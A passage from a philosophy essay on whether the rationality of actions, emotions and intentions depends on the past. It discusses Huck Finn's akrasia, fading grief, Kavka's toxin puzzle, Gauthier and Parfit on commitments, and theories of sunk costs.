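Harry Frankfurt thought that Davidson's approach concentrated on the wrong time. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he argued that a movement is an action if the person guides it as it happens, whatever came before. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never adjust either. The car still moves under her guidance, because she is ready and able to intervene if necessary.

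This seems to explain what is wrong in the climber's case. A second climber might have the same want and belief but begin to let go deliberately. If the man on the rope shouted that he had found a foothold, the second climber could tighten his grip again, but the first couldn't. The two differ in what they can do now, so we can tell them apart without looking at their pasts. Di Nucci argues that deviant chains trouble us because the agent lacks control, and that if action requires control, a movement's causal history alone can't make it an action. Davidson's defenders have tried to account for control in their own terms. Some require the agent's mental states to guide and sustain the movement as well as start it, which makes their view much more like Frankfurt's. Di Nucci thinks these attempts fail because the agent's wants, beliefs and intentions can't fully explain control.

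Readiness to intervene isn't enough to make a reason the basis of an action, though. Suppose a driving instructor in a car with dual controls watches a learner drive perfectly down the same hill. The instructor is as ready and able to intervene as Frankfurt's driver, but the learner is driving. Similarly, suppose a woman gives money to a charity to impress a colleague. She also cares about the charity, and would have given the same amount if the colleague had left the room. Her concern for the charity would have led her to give if necessary, but it isn't why she gave.

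So basing requires a reason to have had an effect, which takes time, though perhaps not much. A habit can also come to depend on a different reason from the one that started it. Suppose two women have cycled to work for ten years. One started to save the bus fare, and the other because her doctor recommended exercise. Each would now stop if she learned that cycling was bad for her heart, but not if the buses became free. If concern for their health keeps them cycling, both now cycle for their health, though only one started for that reason.

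Some actions can be explained only by looking at a longer stretch of the past. Adam Morton, in his half of Morton and Holdcroft's *The Variety of Rationality* (1985), describes a teacher who sets out to make a student feel small. While criticising the student's essay, the teacher notices that the student is afraid of what his family will think, so he pretends to know the father's books. He responds to each of the student's reactions until the student is miserable. The teacher is responsible for every detail of the humiliation, but he didn't have such a detailed aim when he started. His aim developed as he went along, so his state of mind at any one moment doesn't explain the whole performance.

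On Morton's account, the right kind of causal connection varies from one kind of action to another. In all the familiar kinds, though, if the agent's thinking had differed in some respect, the result would have differed in a corresponding respect. The teacher passes this test, since a different fear would have led him to a different lie. The climber fails it, because his nerves would have opened his hand even if he had been planning to hold on.

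A time-slice theorist can accept all this. Hedden already separates the question of what a person's belief is based on from the question of what they ought to believe, and one can do the same for action. The cook ought to add sage, whatever makes him reach for the jar. But in some cases the process that produces an action seems more sensible than the agent's own opinion about what to do.

### Huckleberry Finn

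In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up among slave owners and believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from the woman who owns him. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim and meets two armed men who are looking for runaways. They ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth, finds that he can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong out of weakness.

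Huck's action is akratic: it goes against his own judgement about what he ought to do, all things considered. Philosophers have usually regarded akrasia as plainly irrational, but Nomy Arpaly thinks that acting against one's judgement can be more rational than following it when the judgement is a poor guide to one's reasons. On her reading, Huck's time with Jim has made him aware that Jim is a person like himself, although Huck has never thought this through. That awareness stops him from handing Jim over, so he acts for a good reason without knowing that it is one.

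Karen Jones accepts much of this. In *Emotion, Weakness of Will, and the Normative Conception of Agency*, Jones (2003) argues that emotions can alert people to important reasons that they can't put into words, and even to reasons that their considered judgement denies. But she thinks it isn't enough for an emotion to track reasons, that is, to reliably lead people to do what they have reason to do, since a squirrel that buries nuts before winter might track reasons in this sense too. She holds that rational agents are also committed to guiding themselves by reasons, which above all requires a capacity to monitor themselves.

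Habits and emotions can express an agent's commitment to reasons if they "reason-track because we reason-respond", a phrase quoted in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia* (Hinchman, 2012). Jones argues that they can still express it when the agent's judgement opposes them. The agent may hold a judgement that she would distrust if her self-monitoring were working properly. Acting against that judgement can then express her commitment to reasons more fully than following it would.

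Hinchman objects that an agent who monitors herself can't leave things there. If she finds that she can't bring herself to do what she thinks best, she has to resolve the conflict, either by acting on the judgement or by giving it up. Whether giving it up is an option depends on how one understands the requirement that akratic people violate:

- Narrow: if you judge that you ought to do something, then rationality requires that you intend to do it.
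- Wide: rationality requires that, if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

The narrow version requires Huck to intend to betray Jim for as long as he judges that he ought to, while the wide version also allows him to comply by abandoning the judgement. Hinchman thinks Huck can come to abandon it by reasoning. His inability to go through with the betrayal leads him to mistrust his judgement, and the mistrust reopens the question of what to do.

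Hinchman still regards Huck as irrational while Huck holds the judgement without committing himself to it. But anyone who has just judged what they ought to do, and hasn't yet formed the intention to do it, is briefly in the same state, and nobody concludes that this prevents them from forming the intention rationally. A person can therefore pass through an irrational state during a rational process, much as Podgorski's driver is already responding well to the red light before she brakes.

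If reconsidering matters to the assessment of Huck's lie, the lie's rationality presumably depends on whether he was disposed to reconsider when he told it, rather than on whether he later did. Suppose two Hucks are exactly alike when they tell the men that Jim is white. One lies awake that night and rethinks the whole matter. A falling branch knocks the other unconscious, and he never thinks about it again. Both were disposed to reconsider, and it would be strange if the branch made the second Huck's lie any less rational.

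Hinchman's account is also concerned with whether the judgement is trustworthy from Huck's own point of view, and gives no special weight to where Huck's feelings came from. Hinchman imagines a "Bizarro Huck" who judges that he ought to help Jim escape, but abandons this judgement because he can't bring himself to show such disregard for the law. Bizarro Huck may be reasoning well, even though mistrusting his judgement leads him away from what he has most reason to do. Arpaly and Jones would find his reasoning harder to praise, since they care about whether the feelings that oppose a judgement are responsive to reasons.

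### An expert, a judge and a monitor

Jones returns to the authority of judgement in her 2018 chapter *Towards a Trajectory-Dependent Model of (Human) Rational Agency*. One group of her opponents, the anti-rationalists, think that rationalists exaggerate the importance of conscious deliberation. They say that it plays a relatively small part in people's lives, that people use it to rationalise, and that it isn't the only way to find out what one has reason to do, or necessarily the most reliable. Kirkham reports in *The Many Moral Rationalisms*, a review of the book containing the chapter, that Jones readily admits that deliberation has a small role in daily life and often serves to rationalise.

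But she thinks the anti-rationalists' criticism treats judgement as having the authority of an expert. We defer to experts because they are more likely to be right than we are. If judgement's authority came from its reliability, Huck's moral opinions would lose their authority once his sympathies proved more reliable. Rationalists, however, think judgement has the authority of a judge. A court's ruling settles a dispute because settling disputes is the court's job. A law professor in the public gallery may understand the case better, but her opinion binds nobody. So evidence that judgement is often mistaken doesn't refute the rationalist.

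Jones argues that the judge model fails too. One problem is that if Huck's conclusion binds him just because he has reached it, then he ought to hand Jim over, and his sympathy is merely an obstacle. The model also does little to explain the many things people do every day without deliberating, since they reach no conclusion before acting.

Her alternative treats reflection as a monitor. It has a significant role in regulating what people do, as rationalists believe, but people can also act quickly and emotionally without first deliberating. For example, an experienced nurse might glance at a baby and call a doctor before she can say what worries her. On a monitor model, she needs to be able to notice when her alarm is likely to be misleading, but she doesn't need to have judged that she ought to call. If she had already raised three false alarms that night, or knew that a death on the ward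 had left her jumpy, she would look again before picking up the phone.

There are good reasons to want such regulation. Mackenzie (2010), in *Emotions, Reflection and Moral Agency*, cites evidence that something as trivial as finding a dime can make people more willing to help others, and notes that people feel more compassion for those who resemble them. Hume thought that moral feelings need correction by reflection, just as people learn to correct for illusions of the senses, although some psychologists claim him as a predecessor for the view that moral judgements are gut reactions. Mackenzie objects that by playing down this correction, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes it hard to explain why only some gut reactions are a source of moral knowledge.

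Jones (2012), in *Reply to Nancy Daukas*, describes emotions as a second system of evaluation that is only partly integrated with reflection. Someone with a phobia of dogs may fear old, toothless Fido while judging him harmless. Fear makes Fido look dangerous, as water makes a straight stick look bent, but she needn't believe it. This gap between how things seem and what she believes gives her some room to regulate herself, though not much, because emotions work so fast. Changing the emotion itself can take long retraining.

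Jones also points out that self-monitoring can go wrong because people who ask whether they are reliable on some subject tend to answer, without noticing, the easier question of how competent they feel. An overconfident person will then remain as confident as before. If self-monitoring is what makes fast reactions rational, it has to involve more than asking oneself whether one's reactions are any good. The nurse needs to check hers against something independent, such as what later happened to the babies.

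In *Emotionally guiding our actions*, Mary Carman raises a different problem. Someone can have reliable emotions and monitor them without guiding her action by reasons that she sees as reasons. The nurse may know that her feeling of alarm is trustworthy and treat it like a beep from a well-maintained machine. Her reason for calling the doctor would then be that she feels alarmed, not anything about the baby.

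A defender of Jones can reply that emotions are not much like beeps. Jones compares them to perceptions and thinks they make particular features of a situation stand out. If the baby's colour strikes the nurse as alarming, she arguably already sees it as a reason to do something, even if she couldn't say that the colour was what alarmed her. In the same book as Jones's chapter, Garrett Cullity argues that people can respond to a moral reason without being able to articulate it. He adds that moral theorising has its own danger, because a theory that misses some reasons can blind people to them.

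That reply works better for the nurse than for Huck. Once the doctor had named the baby's colour, the nurse would probably agree that it was what worried her. If someone told Huck that Jim's humanity was a reason to lie to the men with guns, he would deny it. He may be responding to a reason, but he doesn't regard it as one, and monitoring his feelings wouldn't by itself change that. So if rational guidance requires people to recognise their reasons as reasons, Huck doesn't have it, however reliable his sympathies are.

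### Whether self-monitoring needs a history

The earlier phrase "because we reason-respond" suggests one way the past could matter on Jones's view, but it has two readings. The nurse's alarm may track reasons because she has spent twenty years comparing her reactions with what happened to the babies, or because she is ready to correct it now. Only the first reading involves direct dependence on the past.

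Suppose a second nurse has the same reactions, the same readiness to doubt them, and the same apparent memories of a long career. Her memories are false, and her reactions are the freak result of a fever last week. Both nurses see the same baby and call a doctor. A hospital that knew the truth would want to test the second nurse before relying on her, because a fever rarely gives anyone medical skill. But if the tests showed that she was as reliable as the first, her call seems no less rational. The first nurse deserves credit for acquiring her skill, which is a reason to admire her and perhaps to pay her more, but this doesn't obviously affect whether the second nurse should have called.

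A third nurse did spend twenty years training her reactions, but she has become so sure of them that nothing would make her look again. She has the history but not the present readiness to correct herself. If self-monitoring is what makes fast action rational, her judgement looks doubtful, at least on a night when she has reason to mistrust her alarm. Together, the second and third nurses suggest that the readiness to self-correct makes fast action rational, while the history explains where that readiness came from and helps other people judge whether it is there.

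The same goes for Huck. Arpaly explains Huck's behaviour by referring to his time on the raft with Jim, so we can imagine a twin who never spent that time with Jim but woke up this morning with all of Huck's feelings and apparent memories. To match Huck, the twin must be moved by Jim's fear of capture and longing for his family, and must not be equally protective of a murderer who climbed aboard. A boy with these sensitivities seems to be responding to what matters about Jim, even if he acquired them by accident.

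Someone who thinks the past matters directly could say that the accidental feelings don't belong to the twin in the right way, because he has had no chance to reflect on them or reject them. This objection has some force in the first few minutes, when the feelings have had little influence on the rest of his thinking. But if the twin's other attitudes also match Huck's, Huck's feelings are no better integrated with his outlook than the twin's are with his. Huck has never reflectively approved of his sympathies either, and still thinks he ought to have ignored them.

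### Grief that fades

Na'aman's account of emotion gives the past a different role. A woman's father dies, and she is devastated. Three years later, she thinks of him with some sadness but gets on with her life. Her reason for grieving was that her father was dead, and he still is. If grief ought to match its reasons, she seems either to have grieved too much then or to be grieving too little now.

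*The rationality of emotions across time* distinguishes several responses to this puzzle. Some philosophers deny that grief fades as much as the empirical research suggests. Others say that the object of the emotion changes, so the milder feeling is a reasonable response to something new. A third group, including Na'aman and Peter Goldie, holds that the whole course of an emotion can make sense even when it looks wrong at a particular moment. Na'aman argues in *The Rationality of Emotional Change* (2021) that some emotions become less fitting the longer they last, even though the facts that give reason for them stay the same. On this view, three years of grieving help make the woman's present calm fitting.

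Suppose she has a sister who was out of contact and heard about the death only this morning. If the sister felt the same mild sadness, it would seem too little. But the sisters remember different things, so suppose also that someone gives the sister false memories of three years of mourning, and that the two women now feel and believe the same. They are equally ready to reconsider their feelings, so self-monitoring can't explain any difference between them. If the sister's mild sadness is still inappropriate, it is because she hasn't in fact grieved.

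This is somewhat plausible, because remembering that one has mourned doesn't seem to be what makes it all right to feel better. If the first woman lost all memory of the three years except the fact of her father's death, she might be shocked at her own calm and wonder whether she had ever loved him. But her calm would not be heartless, because she did mourn him.

A time-slice theorist can point out that mourning leaves other traces besides memories. The first woman no longer expects her father to ring on Sundays, and she has stopped saving up stories to tell him. Unless the sister has changed in the same ways, the two aren't alike after all. If she has, the accident has done most of what three years of mourning would have done, and it is less clear that she has anything left to do. She has still missed something she might have valued, and she might regret that as a person might regret having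 slept through a funeral.

Na'aman's claim is about whether emotions are fitting, and an unfitting emotion can still be reasonable. Fear of a harmless snake doesn't fit the snake, but it is reasonable in someone whose guide has just said the snake is venomous. Similarly, the sister's mild sadness might not fit her situation, which includes never having mourned, without her being irrational. If so, the time-slice view could be right about rationality even if Na'aman is right that the past directly affects which emotions are fitting.

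That distinction matters when the sisters act on what they feel. Each decides this week to sell their father's house, believing that she has had time to get used to his death. The decision is equally sensible for both, given what they believe. If the second sister later learned that her years of mourning never happened, she might well wish she had waited. But much like Broome's hotel guest, who doesn't know about the fire, she had no way to take into account a fact outside her mind that counted against her choice.

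## Past intentions and past costs as reasons

A man who is about to go away offers his neighbour $30 now to mow his lawn for the next ten weeks. She sincerely agrees and takes the money. Before she agreed, mowing his lawn would have been wasted effort, but nobody would now call her irrational for doing it. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (Mintoff 2002) uses this example to ask how adopting an intention can make such a difference. The agreement also gives her other reasons to mow, such as the unfairness of taking money for nothing. To see what a past intention contributes by itself, we need a case in which nobody else minds whether the person carries it out.

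### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by morning, and she can keep it whether or not she then drinks the toxin.

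She would happily accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But she knows at midnight that by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. If she plans to form the intention now and change her mind in the morning, she doesn't intend to drink. The contract also rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

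Kavka thinks the puzzle shows that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. If they were commands that people gave themselves, she could simply give the command at midnight. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to drink. People can't intend to do something just because they would be paid for intending it, any more than they can believe something just because they would be paid for believing it.

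*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* describes an objection to this diagnosis, which is that people sometimes rationally form intentions because of the benefits of having them. Mintoff discusses an example from Howard Sobel, in which someone offers a nickel now to anyone who intends to hand over a red pencil in five minutes, whether or not they go on to do it. Most people could form that intention. Mintoff infers that handing over the pencil must have become rational, since rational agents don't intend to do irrational things. However, handing over a pencil is so little trouble that hardly anyone would reconsider, so the example doesn't show that anyone could intend to drink the toxin.

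Suppose the woman does somehow form the intention, and it is now the afternoon. Her sister inherited a million dollars this morning and has an identical vial in front of her. Neither has anything to gain by drinking. If the woman has a reason to drink that her sister lacks, it must come from what she intended last night.

### What a decision changes

It is hard to see how she could have created such a reason merely by deciding. In *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, Cullity (2008) describes a patient whose doctor convinces him that a drug will cure him, when it will only harm him. Cullity uses "reason" for facts that count in favour of an action whether or not the agent knows them, so the patient has no reason to take the drug. He decides to take it anyway. Suppose his decision gave him a reason of strength 5 to take the drug, and the drug were merely unpleasant, which gave him a reason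 of strength 3 not to. He would then have most reason to take it, and his mistaken decision would have made itself correct, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

Decisions can still change people's reasons in less questionable ways. A shopper in a supermarket queue notices that her toothpaste costs 5 cents more than a better brand. It isn't worth going back, because she would have to leave the queue that her earlier choice put her in. Someone who finds Melbourne and Tasmania equally attractive, and settles on Tasmania, no longer has a reason to accept a map of Melbourne. A group that decides something by a fair procedure can have a reason of fairness to carry it out, even if the group chose badly. In all these cases, Cullity can explain the change by something besides the decision itself, but the woman with the toxin has nothing similar to cite.

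In *Are Intentions Reasons?*, John Broome (2001) holds that intentions can matter without being reasons, because an intention places a person under a requirement of consistency. In his example, someone who intends to visit Venice violates this requirement by not intending to buy a ticket, but could satisfy it by giving up the trip, and wouldn't need a reason to give it up. In one of Cullity's examples, a woman thinks she ought to stay home and prepare for a meeting, decides to go to a concert anyway, and then is too lazy to book before the tickets sell out. Her laziness is a further failure of rationality, even though she never had good reason to go.

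That requirement concerns attitudes a person has at the same time. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), Broome adds a requirement that links attitudes at different times. Roughly, if a person intends to do something, rationality requires them to still intend it later if the question comes up, unless something has cancelled the intention, such as reconsidering and deciding against it.

Suppose Anna decided on Monday to ring her brother on Friday. On Friday she wonders whether to ring him, but her intention has lapsed without her reconsidering it, and she doesn't remember it. Her friend Beth is in exactly the same state of mind about her own brother, but never decided to ring him. Unless forgetting cancels an intention, Broome's requirement implies that Anna has failed to be fully rational and Beth hasn't. This would be direct backward dependence, because their present states are the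 same.

But it isn't clear that the difference affects how rational their next actions are. If each has equally good reasons to ring and to go to bed early, Anna's going to bed seems no less sensible than Beth's. The only thing that may have gone wrong is that Anna lost an intention earlier in the week, which a time-slice theorist could count as a failure of memory.

### The stability of plans

Michael Bratman gives a more practical reason for sticking to past decisions. People have limited time to think and need to coordinate with one another, so they rely on partial plans, which are useful only if they are fairly stable. A commuter who has decided to take the 8.15 train gains nothing by reconsidering at every street corner. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman emphasises that people usually rely on habits rather than deliberating about whether to reconsider. A habit can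 be reasonable because of its general benefits, even if reconsidering would have been better on a particular day. Bratman restricts this defence to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which is following a generally useful rule when one can see that breaking it would be better.

None of this gives the woman a reason to drink the toxin. She can see immediately that drinking it will make her ill and achieve nothing, so she doesn't need to save time by relying on last night's thinking.

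Temptation is a harder case. A man plans to stop reading at eleven because he has an early start. At eleven he would rather read another chapter, although he knows that tomorrow he will wish he had stopped. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman tries to explain why the man should keep to his plan when the woman shouldn't keep to hers. As Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman rejects both the rule of always carrying out a plan that it was rational to adopt, which decision theorists call resolute choice, and the rule of always doing what one ranks highest at the time. He instead proposes a condition about regret, which is roughly that people should consider whether they will be glad, when the plan is over, that they kept to it. The man will be glad that he stopped reading, but the woman will never regret leaving the toxin alone.

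This gives plausible verdicts, but an expectation of regret is a present state of mind. It would give the man some reason to stop at eleven even if he had never planned to. So it is not obvious how much of his reason to stop comes from his plan.

A choice between equally good options is a clearer test, since reasons can't settle it. Bratman holds that it is always irrational, in at least one respect, to abandon an intention while remaining confident that one's grounds adequately support it. Someone who has settled on Tasmania and still thinks it a good choice would be irrational in this way if they switched to Melbourne, even though Melbourne is just as good. Bratman worries that people who keep switching plans like this cannot govern their lives over time.

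Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, thinks this goes too far. If the traveller has already booked a hotel in Tasmania, she may now have more reason to go there than elsewhere, but that is a present reason, so we don't need a special rule about past intentions. If her preparations have left the options equal, Ferrero sees nothing irrational in switching. Someone who keeps switching will waste a lot of time, which supports a general policy against repeated switching but doesn't make each change of mind irrational.

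Ferrero proposes two weaker constraints. One is that people who intend to do something that takes time must believe they will go on approving of it until it is finished, provided they remain able to do it. The other concerns intentions that people retain in memory. Ferrero regards these as summaries of earlier reasoning, which people can use without going through the reasoning again. A person should keep such an intention if:

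- time and information for deliberating are scarce;
- the person thinks memory has preserved the intention correctly;
- the person thinks the intention is still warranted.

The exception is that the person may adopt another intention that seems equally well supported.

Imagine a hiker who chose her route last night in a warm hut with a good map. At a fork in the path she can't remember why she chose the left-hand route, but she is now cold, and the map is wet. She is in a worse position to decide than she was last night, so she should trust her earlier decision. Her intention matters only because she still has it. A second hiker with the same intention and the same apparent memory of choosing the route should also go left, even if the memory is false. If the first hiker had forgotten her intention completely, Ferrero's constraint wouldn't require her to adopt it again. He acknowledges that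 both constraints apply to combinations of attitudes at a single time, although the attitudes are about other times or come from them. The constraints are therefore compatible with the time-slice view.

### Plans and dispositions that pay

David Gauthier thinks the woman should drink the toxin. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with a story adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and each would do better harvesting together than alone. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida. Once his neighbour has helped him, returning the help would take effort and bring him no benefit. If he always does what is best for him from then on, he won't return it. His neighbour can see this, so she won't help him, and both end up worse off than if they had harvested together.

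The farmer would do better if he could sincerely assure her that he would return her help. To do so, he must believe he will have sufficient reason to return it when the time comes. Gauthier therefore proposes to assess ways of deliberating by their overall effect on a person's life, including both the actions they lead to and those they make possible, such as giving sincere assurances. An action is rational if a way of deliberating that passes this test supports it, even if another action would now be better for the agent.

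Gauthier thinks people should keep a commitment only if they expect to be better off than if they had made none. The woman's commitment to drink the toxin passes this test, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier answers those who find drinking the toxin mad by arguing that it would be worth spending a miserable night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to pour the toxin into her mouth at eight, if that would convince the donor. Making up her mind to drink would secure the same money with less misery. But the straps would leave her with no choice in the morning. If she has only made up her mind, she can still put the vial down, and the benefit of having intended to drink doesn't explain why she shouldn't.

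The test also limits which commitments people can make. In one of Gauthier's examples, the farmer's life goes to level 5 if he gets no help. If he gets help and returns it, he has a 0.8 chance of 8 and a 0.2 chance of 0, so his expected level is 6.4 and giving the assurance looks worthwhile. But if he is unlucky, keeping it will leave him at 0 when he could have had 5 without it, so he won't keep it. If his neighbour knows this, she expects 8 from helping him and 9 from not helping, so she refuses. Gauthier suggests that the farmer could adopt a general policy of giving and keeping assurances, and judge each act by whether the whole policy has left him better off. He could then keep an unlucky assurance, but not carry out a threat if doing so would lose him more than the policy had gained him.

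In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit agrees that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that sometimes leads people to act against their interests, but he denies that this makes those acts rational. In his example, a man and a woman on a desert island can see each other's real intentions. The man keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the woman his slave. She turns herself into a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats whatever the consequences, because he will then see that threatening her is pointless. But in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut.

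Gauthier originally held that acting on a disposition is rational if the agent acquired it because she reasonably believed it would make her life go better. The threat-ignorer acquired hers for this reason, so Gauthier once accepted that she should refuse to hand over the coconut, even though she would die. He later revised his view to require that she still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. Now that the disposition is about to get her killed, she apparently no longer has reason to believe this, so she can rationally hand over the coconut.

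Parfit adds that she would have died some time ago if she had not become a threat-ignorer. In that case, acquiring the disposition did make her life go better on the whole, so the revised view again implies that she should refuse. Parfit also supposes that rescuers have just landed on the beach, so she will soon be free if she gives up the coconut. It is very hard to believe that she should die for a coconut because ignoring threats was once good for her.

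Gauthier could avoid this objection by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes one's life go better. Parfit points out that he would then lose his argument for keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits the farmer while he is asking for help, but not necessarily once he has it. Similarly, the woman's intention benefits her at midnight but not in the afternoon. Gauthier needs past benefits to count for the farmer and the woman without also requiring the threat-ignorer to act in a way that would kill him.

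He might reply that people do better if they believe his theory, because it lets them make useful commitments. Parfit answers that this doesn't make the theory true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally, the belief would be useful but still false.

Even if Gauthier were right, his view need not make rationality depend directly on the past. In the procedure he describes, people identify their earlier commitments and compare how they expect their lives to go with how they would have gone otherwise. Suppose a second farmer falsely remembers giving an assurance and receiving help. He would identify the same commitment and reach the same conclusion as the first. If only a real assurance counted, the second farmer would be irrational to keep what he sincerely takes to be his word. It seems better to say that both farmers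 reason from what they now believe about the past.

### Sunk costs

A woman has spent $80 restoring an old radio. The last part costs another $50, and the radio would be worth $40 to her if it worked and nothing if left unfinished. The $80 is a sunk cost, meaning one that she can't recover. Her total loss is $80 if she stops and $90 if she finishes. The $80 is part of both totals, so it gives her no reason to choose either option. If the working radio were worth $60 to her, she should finish it, even though she would still lose $70 on the whole project.

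In *Sunk Costs*, Bass explains this advice by comparing two people who differ only in their past costs. Suppose another woman found an identical half-restored radio by the roadside, and now has the same amount of money, tastes and expectations as the first woman. She clearly shouldn't pay $50 for something worth $40 to her. According to standard decision theory, only those present facts matter, so the first woman shouldn't either.

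Bass objects that the same argument would make promises irrelevant. It implies that someone who made a secret promise to a dying man should do the same thing as someone who has the same preferences, assets and expectations but made no promise. A defender of the standard theory might say that the person who promised values being someone who keeps promises. Bass replies that people could equally value being someone who honours sunk costs. He concludes that the standard theory is incomplete, although he still thinks people should often ignore sunk costs.

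His objection is more of a problem for that theory than for the time-slice view. Someone who believes that he made a promise is in a different state of mind from someone who doesn't, and a time-slice theorist can let that belief matter directly, without turning it into a belief about future benefits. The radio case raises the corresponding question of why believing that one has spent $80 should matter.

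### Redeeming a sacrifice

Thomas Kelly gives one answer in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004). People can't undo a past sacrifice, but they can sometimes affect whether it was in vain. Kelly thinks it can be reasonable to care about this, and so to continue for the sake of past sacrifices. Suppose the woman would value not having wasted her $80 at $15. Finishing then gives her $5 more than stopping (40 + 15 − 50 = 5). The woman who found her radio sacrificed nothing for it, so she should still stop.

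The past costs matter here through a present preference. If a third woman falsely remembers spending $80 on her radio and cares just as much about redeeming that sacrifice, finishing is as rational for her as for the first woman. She won't get what she wants, because she made no sacrifice to redeem, but she has no way of knowing that. Whether it is rational for her to try therefore doesn't depend on the actual past, even though her success does.

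Kelly's defence also depends on whether finishing a project redeems what was spent on it. Spending $130 to end up with a $40 radio may seem to increase the waste. The idea is more persuasive, but also more dangerous, when people have made sacrifices for a cause. A senior Irish Republican Army leader said in 1978 that years of violence had achieved virtually nothing, but that the movement couldn't give up and admit that its dead had died for nothing. The wish to redeem earlier deaths can lead to more deaths, which people then want to redeem too.

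### Hiding a misfortune

Ryan Doody appeals to a different present desire. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (2019), he says that people suffer diachronic misfortune when a series of choices leaves them worse off, by their own standards, than another series that was available. He compares two game shows. In one, a contestant must put a $50 voucher in one of two boxes and then choose a box to take home. She slightly prefers the beach holiday in box B to the ski holiday in box A, so she puts the voucher in box B. Then she changes her mind and takes the ski holiday without the voucher. She seems to have acted irrationally, since she could have had both the ski holiday and the $50.

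In the other show, she wants a ranch holiday, and everyone knows there is a five-in-six chance that it is in box B. She puts her voucher there. The holiday turns out to be in box A, so she takes that box and loses the voucher. She has lost the same amount, but this seems merely unlucky.

Doody's explanation is that the first contestant could have hidden her misfortune, whereas the second could not. If the first had taken the beach holiday and the voucher, everything would have seemed to go to plan. Doody thinks people have a standing desire to tell plausible and flattering stories about themselves, because they want others to see them as good teammates. The first contestant strikes us as irrational because she passed up a chance to satisfy that desire. This would explain why there seem to be diachronic norms even if there are none.

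In *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, Doody uses the same desire to defend some decisions to continue. If the woman leaves the radio in pieces, her friends will see that she misjudged the project, whereas if she finishes it, they needn't learn that it wasn't worth the money. When avoiding that embarrassment is worth more than $10 to her, she does better to finish. Her reason to finish doesn't depend directly on the past, since a woman who found her radio, but whose friends wrongly believe she spent $80 on it, may have just as much embarrassment to avoid.

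Doody thinks people have internalised the desire for a good reputation so thoroughly that they feel it even without an audience. His explanation is less convincing when we stipulate that someone cares only about money. If that person trades an apple for a banana and back again, paying a nickel each time, the trades still look irrational. Doody replies that we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about such unusual agents. He may be right, but someone who believes in diachronic norms will regard those intuitions as the best evidence for those norms, because the example leaves out the desire for a good reputation.

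### Changing one's preferences to fit the past

In the accounts of Kelly and Doody, the woman can admit that the radio is worth only $40 to her. She might instead persuade herself that it is worth more. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, model people who adopt preferences that would justify their earlier choices. After learning how things have turned out, a person chooses an action and a preference to maximise

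(1 − γ) × material utility + γ × rationalization utility.

Material utility measures how good the outcome is by the person's real preferences. Rationalization utility is the value of the person's whole course of action minus the value of the best course available from the start, both judged by the adopted preference, so it can't be higher than zero. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, represents how much the person cares about justifying the past.

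In the radio case, if the woman stops, her material utility is −80. Her rationalization utility is also at best −80, because she would have done at least 80 better by never starting, however much she decides she likes radios. Her total is therefore at best −80. If she finishes, her material utility is −90. But if she can persuade herself that the radio is worth at least $130 to her, then starting and finishing it was the best course, and her rationalization utility is zero. Her total is then −90 × (1 − γ), which is better than −80 if γ is more than 1/9. So even a fairly weak desire to justify herself can make her finish. The woman who found her radio has no mistake to justify, so she stops.

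The model's main prediction applies when earlier and later actions complement each other, so that doing more of one makes doing more of the other more worthwhile. People who, in hindsight, did too much at first will tend to do too much later, and those who did too little at first will tend to do too little later. Eyster (2002) calls the second pattern an "unsunk-cost effect" in *Rationalizing the Past*, which presents an earlier version of the model. For example, someone who passed up a chance to buy something cheaply may refuse to pay a higher price for it later, even though it would still be worth buying.

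The newer model also predicts when sunk costs will not affect people. Someone who has paid $100 for a basketball ticket may drive through a snowstorm to use it, because they can exaggerate how much they love basketball. But someone who has paid $100 for a financial option, and would lose another $20 by exercising it, will let it expire, because nobody can convince themselves that losing $120 is better than losing $100. If people simply hated to waste what they had paid for, we might expect them to exercise the option too.

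Eyster regards a theatre study by Arkes and Blumer (1985) as the most convincing experiment on sunk costs. The researchers arranged for randomly chosen buyers of season tickets at Ohio University to receive an unexpected discount. Those who paid the full $15 went to about 4.1 of the first five plays on average, while those who received a discount went to about 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season. This is good evidence that past payments affect behaviour, but it doesn't show why. The people who paid more may have talked themselves into liking the theatre, or they may have wanted their money's worth.

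Eyster and colleagues aim to predict what people do, not to judge whether it is rational, but their model creates a difficulty for the time-slice view. Suppose the woman persuades herself so completely that she now really values the radio at $130, while a collector has always valued such radios at that price. Each has a half-restored radio and pays $50 for the last part. If they now have the same beliefs and desires, the time-slice view has to treat their decisions as equally rational, even though she came to value the radio this much to avoid admitting a mistake. One can criticise how she came to want the radio, but it is hard to see why she should now refuse to pay $50 for something she values at $130. In the model, though, she does not deceive herself this completely unless γ is 1. Otherwise, her real preferences still carry some weight, and by those she would do better to stop.

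## Earlier options and risks in a sequence of choices

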